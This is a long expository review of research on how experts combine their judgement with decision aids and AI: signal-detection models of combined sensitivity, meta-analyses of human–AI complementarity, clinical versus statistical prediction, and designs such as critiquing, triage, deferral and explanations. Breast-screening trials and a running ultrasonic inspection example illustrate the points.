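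People do seem to adjust to both predictive values. Schuler pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking when more of the alarms were right (a regression coefficient of .74), and more often accepted silence without checking when silence was more often right (.89). Checking dropped more steeply for silence than for alarms as the aid improved, though the difference was not quite significant (*p* = .08).

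The evidence is mixed on whether the two responses are fully separate, with false alarms affecting only compliance and misses only reliance. In a 2007 experiment that Schuler describes, Dixon and colleagues gave people an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time and made either only false alarms or only misses. Misses reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People whose aid raised false alarms also did worse at a second task than people with no aid. By contrast, Wickens and Colcombe found in the same year that student pilots did better when an aid for spotting air traffic conflicts raised four false alarms for every miss than when it made both mistakes equally often. A pilot may be able to dismiss a false alarm quickly, which would make it less harmful than a missed aircraft.

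How often people ignore alarms also depends on whether they can check them. Manzey and colleagues (2014) had participants run a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. When most alarms were false and participants couldn't check them, they ignored many, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was genuine, even if checking took more effort. When the second task was more demanding, they again ignored alarms. The inspector can always open the side views, so she may keep checking marks until parts start to queue up.

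### Is a poor aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid has to be to do more good than harm. Reliability here means the share of the aid's verdicts that are right, counting both alarms and silences. They used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people's performance with an imperfect aid and without one. According to Schuler, reliability accounted for 41 per cent of the variance, and aids stopped helping when reliability fell to about 70 per cent. Below that, people diagnosed less accurately with the aid than without it.

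Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold below which an aid stops helping at about 75 per cent reliability. They note that people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may not stop using it when they should. People with a second task may also keep using a poor aid because they accept some loss of accuracy to protect their performance on that task.

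A later experiment suggests that a bad aid doesn't always do much damage. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) tested aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. With the worst aid, people came close to the best performance possible with it. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) gives the reason, which is that the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. The result still counts against treating 70 per cent as a fixed limit, because people who were close to the optimum with a 60 per cent aid can't have fallen far below their unaided level.

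The threshold is also of little use when flaws are rare. An aid that never marked anything would be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 segments, or 99 per cent, while missing every flaw. An aid that found 70 per cent of the flaws and passed 70 per cent of the sound segments would meet the threshold exactly, but only 70 of its 3,040 marks would be on real flaws. A designer can use the 70 per cent figure from laboratory tasks as a warning that an aid below it may do harm, but an aid that passes it may still not be good enough for inspection.

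### The most that a pair can achieve

To find out how good a pair could be, we need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on how cautious the judge is. Signal detection theory provides one, called *sensitivity* or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0. The aid with a 95 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 3.3. Despite the name, d′ is different from the physicians' sensitivity, which is only the hit rate.

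Imagine that the inspector and the aid each turn a segment into a number, which is the strength of the evidence for a flaw. Each number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. On average, a flaw raises the inspector's number by d₁ and the aid's by d₂. To combine them, we add the two numbers with weights w₁ and w₂. A flaw then raises the sum by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. The variance of the sum is w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂, where ρ is the correlation between the random parts, or *noise*, of the two numbers. The pair's sensitivity is the rise divided by the standard deviation:

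d′ = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂).

This is highest when w₁ is proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and w₂ to d₂ − ρd₁. Substituting these weights gives the most that the pair can achieve:

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the inspector's d′ is 1.5 and the aid's is 2.0. If half the segments were flawed, and misses and false alarms were equally serious, the inspector alone would be right 77 per cent of the time and the aid alone 84 per cent.

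| Correlation of their noise (ρ) | Best d′ for the pair | Share of correct verdicts | Inspector's weight, if the aid's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 89% | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 85% | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% | 0 |

When the inspector's noise is independent of the aid's, the two together do much better than the aid alone. When the correlation between their noise is 0.5, almost all of that gain is gone. At 0.75, the ratio of the inspector's sensitivity to the aid's, the best weight for the inspector's opinion is zero.

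A second opinion helps because it can correct the first. If an inspector mistakes a harmless ripple in the material for a flaw, an aid with independent noise will probably find nothing odd there, and its low score will pull the combined score down. But if the ripple misleads both, the aid's score will also be high, and combining the two will repeat the mistake. The inspector and the aid could also miss the same flaws, for example close to the back wall. Their agreement that the area is sound would then be little more reliable than one opinion.

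Independent opinions are especially valuable when the target is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one has assessed the patient and suspects the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent. If both suspect it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 per cent. If they always made the same errors, the second opinion would leave the chance at 6.5 per cent.

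The formula also helps explain why poor aids do harm. An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, with signals in half the cases and no bias towards either answer, has a d′ of about 1.05. A person with a d′ of 1.5, and noise independent of the aid's, could reach 1.83 by using it. In theory, even an aid at the threshold provides useful information, so if people do worse with it, the problem must be how they use it.

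### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much of the possible gain from working with an aid people obtain. Across three experiments, 113 participants recruited from a university decided whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer had been correct.

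In the pooled data from the experiments, the aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54. Bartlett and McCarley then used each participant's unaided d′ to calculate what that person would have scored under several strategies.

| Strategy | How much higher d′ would have been than it was |
|---|---|
| Combine the strength of both sources of evidence with the best weights | 1.00 |
| Adjust one's own caution by the best amount after each verdict | 0.69 |
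| Report a signal if either member does | 0.46 |
| Always follow the better of the two | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid's verdict 93 per cent of the time, at random | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.27 |

Participants did better than they would have by tossing a coin, but worse than if each had always followed either their own judgment or the aid's, whichever was better overall. The aid's was usually better, so most participants would have improved by always copying it.

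Shared errors can't explain the shortfall. The computer generated the aid's evidence at random for each image, based only on the correct colour, so its noise was independent of the participant's. Participants didn't achieve complementarity even though the conditions for it were unusually good.

Bartlett and McCarley think the most likely explanation is that people adjusted their caution too little. After the aid reports a signal, people should need less of their own evidence to report one too, and after it reports no signal, they should need more. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Another explanation, in which each person defers to the aid in some fixed share of disagreements, fitted the data almost equally well. Under either explanation, participants showed disuse, meaning they gave the aid's verdict too little weight.

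More information from the aid didn't help. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, which should have helped people judge when to doubt it. The gains in those experiments were 0.48 and 0.58, compared with 0.55 in the one without the number. Earning points for correct answers made no clear difference either. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, by the same two researchers, found that changing the format of the aid's evidence didn't solve the problem.

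These participants were not experts, and judging dots isn't a skill people train for. But the inefficiency doesn't seem to be specific to dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it in simulated security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found it when people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People may be better at using each other's opinions than an aid's. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people combined their judgements considerably more efficiently than a person and an aid did.

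In the 2021 experiment with three aids, the 85 and 96 per cent aids offered more to gain than the 60 per cent one. People did better with them, but they also fell further short of what was possible.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) published the first large meta-analysis of complementarity, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results in total. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

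The combination did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two members, with an effect size of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So on average there was augmentation but no complementarity, and leaving the task to the stronger member would have given better results.

The average conceals large differences, which depended most clearly on who was better to begin with.

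| Experiments | Combination compared with the better member (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19, not significantly different from 0 |

Two tasks from one of the studies in the review illustrate the first difference. The AI was 73 per cent accurate in both. People identifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI. They would have done better to accept all the AI's answers.

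Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but there is a simpler reason to expect some of the pattern. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision. If she is better than the AI, she needs to use only a little of its information for the two together to beat either alone. If she is worse, she must first make up the whole gap between them, which she can do only by giving up most of her own answers.

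The finding for creation tasks is less certain because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks divide more naturally, because a person can supply the idea for a text and leave the routine passages to the AI. In most decision tasks, the AI and the person each make the whole decision, and the person then has to choose between two answers. Reading a wing cover with marks is a decision task of this kind.

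Having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few results it could easily have been chance.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same team's earlier review for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents keep the new review up to date by searching for papers, deciding which ones qualify and extracting the numbers. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to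 0.52).

The intervals around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and the two reviews cover different tasks, so we can't conclude that teamwork is getting worse. But more capable AI has evidently not produced complementarity by itself. The trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who could use it, fits this pattern.

This time, in experiments that divided the labour, augmentation was greater and the combination did better relative to its stronger member. Explanations from the AI were also associated with more augmentation, contrary to the earlier result. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses, because experiments that divide the labour may differ from the others in many ways. The method also needs more testing, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, and an agent that misreads a study design could distort the average without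 anyone noticing.

A bigger problem is that fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 results include the AI's performance on its own. For the rest, we know whether people did better or worse with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

### The case for the formula

The argument for using a formula without an expert predates these experiments. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which a clinician and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training. The formula did about as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half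 of the studies, and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced clinicians did not do noticeably better.

A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, while a clinician may weigh them differently after a bad night. It also gives weak evidence a small weight, which people find hard to do consistently.

Meehl himself gave the best-known reply. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we know that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, and anyone who knows about this one should overrule it. For the wing cover, the equivalent might be a note in the workshop log that somebody dropped a tool on the part. Sokol and colleagues' physician, who knows which patient is recovering, also has this kind of information.

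This reply only works if experts recognise real exceptions and leave the other cases alone. Suppose a formula is right in 90 of 100 cases. An inspector who overrules it four times and is right three times raises the total to 92. If she overrules it 20 times and is right six times, she spoils 14 good answers and the total falls to 82. When both kinds of error are equally serious, she improves on the formula only if more than half of her overrulings are right. If a missed flaw is much worse than a false alarm, overrulings that add a defect can be wrong more often than those that remove one and still be worthwhile. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who could overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula, apparently because they saw too many exceptions.

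Whether an expert can tell exceptions from ordinary cases depends on how she learned. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their disagreement about intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied people such as fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation offers regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Confidence is not a reliable sign, because people can be just as sure of a worthless intuition. Kahneman and Klein also thought that algorithms outdo people when the clues are too weak for people to use consistently, and when the task is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention.

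The inspector probably meets the first condition, since sound travels through a wing cover in a regular way. The second is more doubtful. If she reports a flaw, someone may cut the part open or scan it again, and she will find out whether she was right. If she passes a flawed part, it leaves the factory, and she may never learn of her mistake. Her intuition about false alarms could therefore be much better than her intuition about missed flaws. This is a reason to trust her more when she rejects a mark she has examined than when she says an unmarked area looks fine.

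The studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed can't settle whether an aid should replace the inspector, because they mostly compared a person alone with a formula alone. A pair can in principle beat both, even when the formula is much more accurate than the person. If their noise is independent, an inspector with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could together reach a d′ of about 3.35. The studies do suggest that the inspector shouldn't combine the two opinions herself. One could record her rating before she sees the aid's, and combine the two with a fixed rule.

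### When the aid alone becomes the better choice

Amin and colleagues work out what happens when the person combines the opinions but makes one particular mistake. In their model, an expert and an aid each estimate an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a flaw, from a number of clues, some of which they share. The *overlap*, λ, is the fraction of the aid's clues that the expert already has. When the two are equally precise, λ equals the correlation ρ of their noise.

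In the model, an expert who understood the overlap would count the shared clues once and would always do at least as well with the aid as without it. Amin and colleagues assume instead that she treats the aid's estimate as independent of her own, a mistake called *correlation neglect*, and so counts the shared clues twice. If both estimates depend on the same faint echo, for instance, she takes the aid's agreement as confirmation, although it comes from evidence she has already used.

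The effect depends on how good the aid is. Amin and colleagues measure this by *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the expert's evidence and τ_A that of the aid's. The average squared errors are then:

- expert alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H);
- aid alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A);
- expert with the aid: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

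The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap. If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the formulas give these results.

| Overlap | Expert alone is best | Expert with aid is best | Aid alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never | τ_A below 2.56 | τ_A above 2.56 |
| 0.50 | Never | τ_A below 1.41 | τ_A above 1.41 |
| 0.67 | τ_A below 0.67 | τ_A from 0.67 to 1.11 | τ_A above 1.11 |
| 0.85 | τ_A below 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

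With an overlap of a half, the expert should use the aid until it is about 1.4 times as precise as she is. Beyond that, the aid does better alone. With an overlap of two thirds, a weak aid makes her decisions worse, and the pair is best only in a narrow range. Above an overlap of 0.75, the pair is never best, so the expert should decide alone until the aid becomes more precise than she is, and the aid should decide alone after that. At any overlap, a good enough aid does better alone, provided that the expert keeps making the same mistake.

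In both the model and the pooled experiments, combinations do well when the person is the stronger member and badly when the AI is much stronger, and an accurate aid may not help an expert who already recognizes what it detects. Amin and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in which AI predictions worsened some diagnoses because the radiologists didn't combine them properly with their own information.

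The exact thresholds are less certain, because they assume bell-shaped errors and an expert who ignores the overlap completely and never learns. No one has measured the overlap for most real tasks. Amin and colleagues argue that it stays roughly constant as AI improves, but that is true only if the AI keeps using the same kinds of information; adding a new sensor would change the overlap.

Correlation neglect also can't fully explain failed partnerships. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the overlap was zero, so neglecting it should have done no harm, but participants still fell far short because they gave the aid too little weight. The two mistakes could even offset each other, since an inspector who discounts the aid also discounts the clues she would otherwise count twice. Training her to trust the aid more might then worsen her performance where she and the aid share errors, such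 as close to the back wall, and improve it where the aid has evidence of its own.

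## Which forms of support help experts most?

The designs with the best evidence leave the judgement to the expert and use the aid either to decide how much attention a case gets or to check the expert's answer. A Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women combined both uses and found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Explanations of the aid's advice have helped less than advocates hoped. No study has compared all the designs on one task, so any ranking must rely on experiments that also differ in the aid, the task and the people doing it.

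The table lists the main designs, although a real product often combines several of them.

| Design | What the expert sees, and when | What she must do | On the wing cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The aid's answer, together with the case | Accept or overrule it | The scan opens with the aid's marks already on it. |
| Own judgement first | The case alone, then the aid's answer | Commit to an answer, then reconsider it | The inspector lists suspect areas before she turns on the marks. |
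| Critique | An objection, if her work seems wrong | Correct or defend her work | The aid objects when she passes an area with a weakened back-wall echo. |
| Triage | A score that ranks the cases | Give high-ranking cases more attention | Two inspectors read the most suspicious areas and one reads the rest. |
| Deferral | Only the cases the aid hands over | Decide those cases | The aid passes areas in mid-panel and gives her those near the back wall. |
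| Explanation | Reasons for the aid's answer | Judge whether the reasons hold | The aid displays the echo that led to each mark. |

### An expert who fetches data for the machine

An extreme form of giving advice first leaves the expert hardly anything to judge. Many *expert systems* of the 1980s, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, worked this way. *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods, 1987) reports observations of technicians using one to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program requested a measurement, and the technician took it and typed in the result, repeating this until the program named a fault. The technician's job was to gather data and carry out the repair.

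The work often departed from that plan. Some instructions were ambiguous, technicians made slips that the program could not detect, and some faults lay outside its knowledge. Technicians who formed their own idea of the fault and corrected the program's course did better than those who only followed its requests. The study covered one program and a handful of people, so we can't infer from it how common these problems are. But it does show that a data gatherer needs expertise, because somebody has to notice when the program is going wrong, and the design gave the technicians little help with that.

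### Criticising the expert's answer

With a critiquing program, the expert does the work and the program flags possible mistakes. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested one in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999) with blood-bank technologists, who have to find out which antibodies in a patient's blood would attack donated blood. They test the patient's blood against cells of known types and rule out antibodies one by one. In the study, the technologists worked on screen much as they would on paper, and the program interrupted when they ruled out an antibody wrongly, skipped a check or gave an answer that didn't fit the data.

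Thirty-two technologists took part, half of them with the criticism switched on. On three cases within the program's competence, nobody who received criticism answered wrongly, while about a third to three fifths of the others did, depending on the case. On a fourth case, which went beyond the program's knowledge, about a fifth of the technologists with criticism answered wrongly, compared with half of those without.

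The fourth case matters most, because an incompetent aid often makes people perform worse than they would without it, yet this one still seems to have helped. One likely reason is that the technologists had done their own analysis and could compare it with the program's criticisms. Another is that the program criticised individual steps, which are easier to check than a finished diagnosis. But a fifth of 16 people is only about three, and identifying antibodies follows unusually clear rules.

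A program also needs a record of an expert's steps to criticise them. A technologist creates one when she crosses out antibodies on a screen. Because a radiologist can look at an X-ray and see nothing wrong without recording any of her reasoning, an aid for radiologists can usually criticise only the final answer.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the large-scale use of software with a *safety net* in German breast screening. Two radiologists read every examination, and either could choose to use the software. A radiologist using it first read the images without any marks. If she called an examination unsuspicious but the model rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and outlined the suspicious region, and she had to accept or reject the alert.

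Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts among the 260,739 women whose examinations at least one radiologist read with the software, fewer than one for every 100 women. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts. Of all the alerts, 204, or about one in 11, led to a diagnosis of cancer in a woman whose examination the radiologist had been about to pass as normal, although the second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer, so we can't tell from their data how much disuse there was.

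### What judging first costs

The safety net works because the radiologist commits to her own reading before she sees the aid's. The Columbia experiment, in which doctors deferred more when they saw the advice first, suggests that this order protects against misuse, but it may also increase disuse. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI aid in *Who Goes First?*. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the aid less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

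Asking for a judgement first therefore makes people hold on to their own answer, but doesn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. This helps when the aid is poor and hurts when it is better than they are. Asking first also takes time, because an inspector who reads the whole wing cover and then goes through the aid's marks does more work than one who starts from the marks. The German safety net limits this extra work by interrupting only on a strong disagreement.

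### Breast screening with marks on every image

Breast screening has the longest record of trials of decision support. The first generation of software, *computer-aided detection*, marked suspicious spots on the images. Users were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks, so the idea of judging first is older than today's AI.

In 2007 Fenton, Taplin, Carney and their co-workers published data on 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and biopsies rose by about 20 per cent. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the facilities, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of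 overall accuracy that is 1 for perfect judgement and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with digital images in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and the software no longer seemed to increase false alarms. But the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software found 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without it. They may have searched less carefully when they expected the software to mark suspicious areas. The researchers did not assign the software at random in either study, so differences between clinics or patients may explain part of the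 results.

The software looked more useful as a replacement for a second radiologist. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each examination, while American clinics usually have one. The 2008 randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. This is consistent with the American studies, because software that helps a single reader only a little may still help about as much as a second reader would.

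### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used a newer model in a different way. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The trial randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, which worked as follows:

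1. The model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the model also marked suspicious spots, but the instructions were to turn the marks on only at the end of the reading.
4. The model flagged roughly the top 1 per cent as extra-high risk. Radiologists were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

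The new model differed from computer-aided detection mainly in triage. It determined how many radiologists looked at each examination, whereas the older software added marks without changing how the work was organised. The timing of advice changed much less, since with both systems radiologists were meant to look at the examination before they saw the marks.

The trial deliberately showed radiologists the score first, to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is rare among low scores should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high scores should help them miss fewer cancers. The trial thus relied on experts' tendency to be influenced by an aid, which misled radiologists in the bias experiment when the suggestions were false. The influence had limits, since radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent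 of the women whom the model had flagged as extra-high risk.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. A screening method that misses more cancers should result in more interval cancers. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and with the interval-cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

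| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51), with almost no increase in false alarms. The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance (*p* = .41). The trial was designed to rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly did so, with a confidence interval for the ratio of 0.65 to 1.18.

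The table also shows that AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following interval. If the aid had only found interval cancers sooner, the two differences would be about equal. Chance may account for some of the gap, and some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening or later. Others may never have caused any harm. Finding these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it only exposes women to needless treatment.

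The types of cancer found don't show whether the additional detections helped patients. AI-supported screening found more cancers of aggressive types, such as triple-negative (16 compared with 6), and no more of the mildest pre-invasive kind (3 in each group). But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

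The 44 per cent saving is in the number of readings. Most of the readings avoided were second readings of examinations with low scores, which are probably quick. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the model had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. If Swedish radiologists work in a similar way, they saved less than 44 per cent of their time.

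### How much of the gain came from triage?

Triage accounts for nearly all the saving in readings, but it may contribute little to the extra cancers found. In Germany two radiologists still read every examination, and detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after adjustment. The comparison was not randomised, because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software. Still, it suggests that a better model and a well-timed alert can help radiologists find more cancers without changing who reads each examination. The Swedish model was also far newer than the software in the American studies, and the comparison was with two readers instead of one.

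*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did the first reading without seeing the model's result. Any examination that the model rated above a threshold went to a joint discussion. According to AuntMinnie, one radiologist plus the model flagged 261 of the 269 cancers that screening found, while two radiologists flagged 250. The model alone flagged 246. Keeping the two opinions separate until both are recorded prevents either from biasing the other, and a rule then determines which cases need discussion.

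Hernström and colleagues point out that detection rose by only 4 to 5 per cent in ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study. They suggest that MASAI did better because its radiologists had the scores and marks while reading, but they also note that the software was different. No trial has yet compared the two designs using the same model.

Triage may lead people to look less carefully at low-ranked cases. The German data allow a rough check. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one of them had used the software, and 25 in 107,164 women (0.23 per 1,000) when neither had seen the tag. This difference is far from proof that the tag made radiologists careless, because the numbers are small and unadjusted, and radiologists in both groups referred about 5 per cent of these examinations for discussion. In the group without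 the software, untagged examinations contained 12.5 cancers per 1,000, over 50 times the rate among tagged ones.

Few of the tagged examinations contained cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared all of them without a radiologist reading them. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6 per cent in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower. The calculation counts only detected cancers, so it leaves out any that both the model and the radiologists missed.

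### Letting a model choose who decides

If no one read the tagged examinations, triage would become deferral, in which the aid decides some cases and leaves the rest to the expert. In the simple version, the aid defers cases when the model's confidence is low, like the single-model system that referred only doubtful marks to the inspector. Leibig and colleagues tested this approach on past mammograms, and Eisemann and colleagues report that it gave better results than either the model or radiologists alone.

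But a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the expert. *Learned deferral* takes this into account, an approach that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel set out in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). For each case, the system estimates the chance *m* that the model is right and the chance *e* that the expert is right. If *c* is the cost of the expert's time, measured in errors, the system should defer when

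*e* − *m* > *c*.

Suppose the wing cover has 100 areas of each of three kinds. The numbers shown here are how many areas of each kind the model and the inspector judge correctly. The confidence rule refers any kind of area on which the model is right less than 80 per cent of the time. For simplicity, *c* is zero.

| Kind of area | Model right | Inspector right | Confidence rule | Learned deferral |
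|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the panel | 97 | 92 | Model: 97 | Model: 97 |
| Close to the back wall | 70 | 85 | Inspector: 85 | Inspector: 85 |
| Possible porosity | 60 | 58 | Inspector: 58 | Model: 60 |
| Total right | 227 | 235 | 240 | 242 |
| Areas the inspector reads | 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Both kinds of deferral beat either the model or the inspector alone. Learned deferral gets only two more areas right than the confidence rule, but it halves the number the inspector has to read, because it doesn't send her areas where she can't help. Neither the model nor the inspector is good at identifying porosity, so a sensible engineer would send those areas for another kind of test.

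*e* is hard to know, because the system needs a record of the inspector's verdicts on areas where somebody later established the truth, with enough verdicts for every kind of area. Collecting enough takes a long time when flaws are rare. If she has met 20 flaws close to the back wall and found 17, her hit rate there is 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 per cent. A model with a hit rate of 70 per cent could therefore be better or worse than she is. Inspectors also differ from one another and change with practice, so one person's record may be misleading when a colleague takes over.

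Deferral can also change the inspector's accuracy, which it depends on. She made those verdicts while reading ordinary parts. When she receives only difficult areas, she may tire sooner or come to expect a flaw in each one, and she no longer sees sound material for comparison. Most research on learned deferral has used recorded human decisions, which can't show this effect. As under review by exception, she also never sees a flaw that the model has confidently passed.

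### Do explanations help?

Explanations may make an AI's advice more persuasive without helping experts tell good advice from bad. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain over showing the AI's confidence. People who saw explanations accepted the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was right.

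In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared explanations with ways of making people think first. Their 199 online participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and its reasons straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these three designs, which the researchers called *cognitive forcing*, than with explanations. They rated the most effective designs lowest, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

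The participants in both studies were lay people, who can seldom check an explanation against their own knowledge. An expert may be able to, but only if the explanation gives her something to check. The ultrasonic aid might highlight the patch of the scan that led to a mark, but the inspector would have looked there anyway, and the highlight looks the same whether the cause is a flaw or a harmless ripple. If the explanation is instead that the back-wall echo is weaker there than in the surrounding area, she can check this in the side view. She might still be misled, as the dermatology physicians were when a cited source seemed to support a wrong answer.

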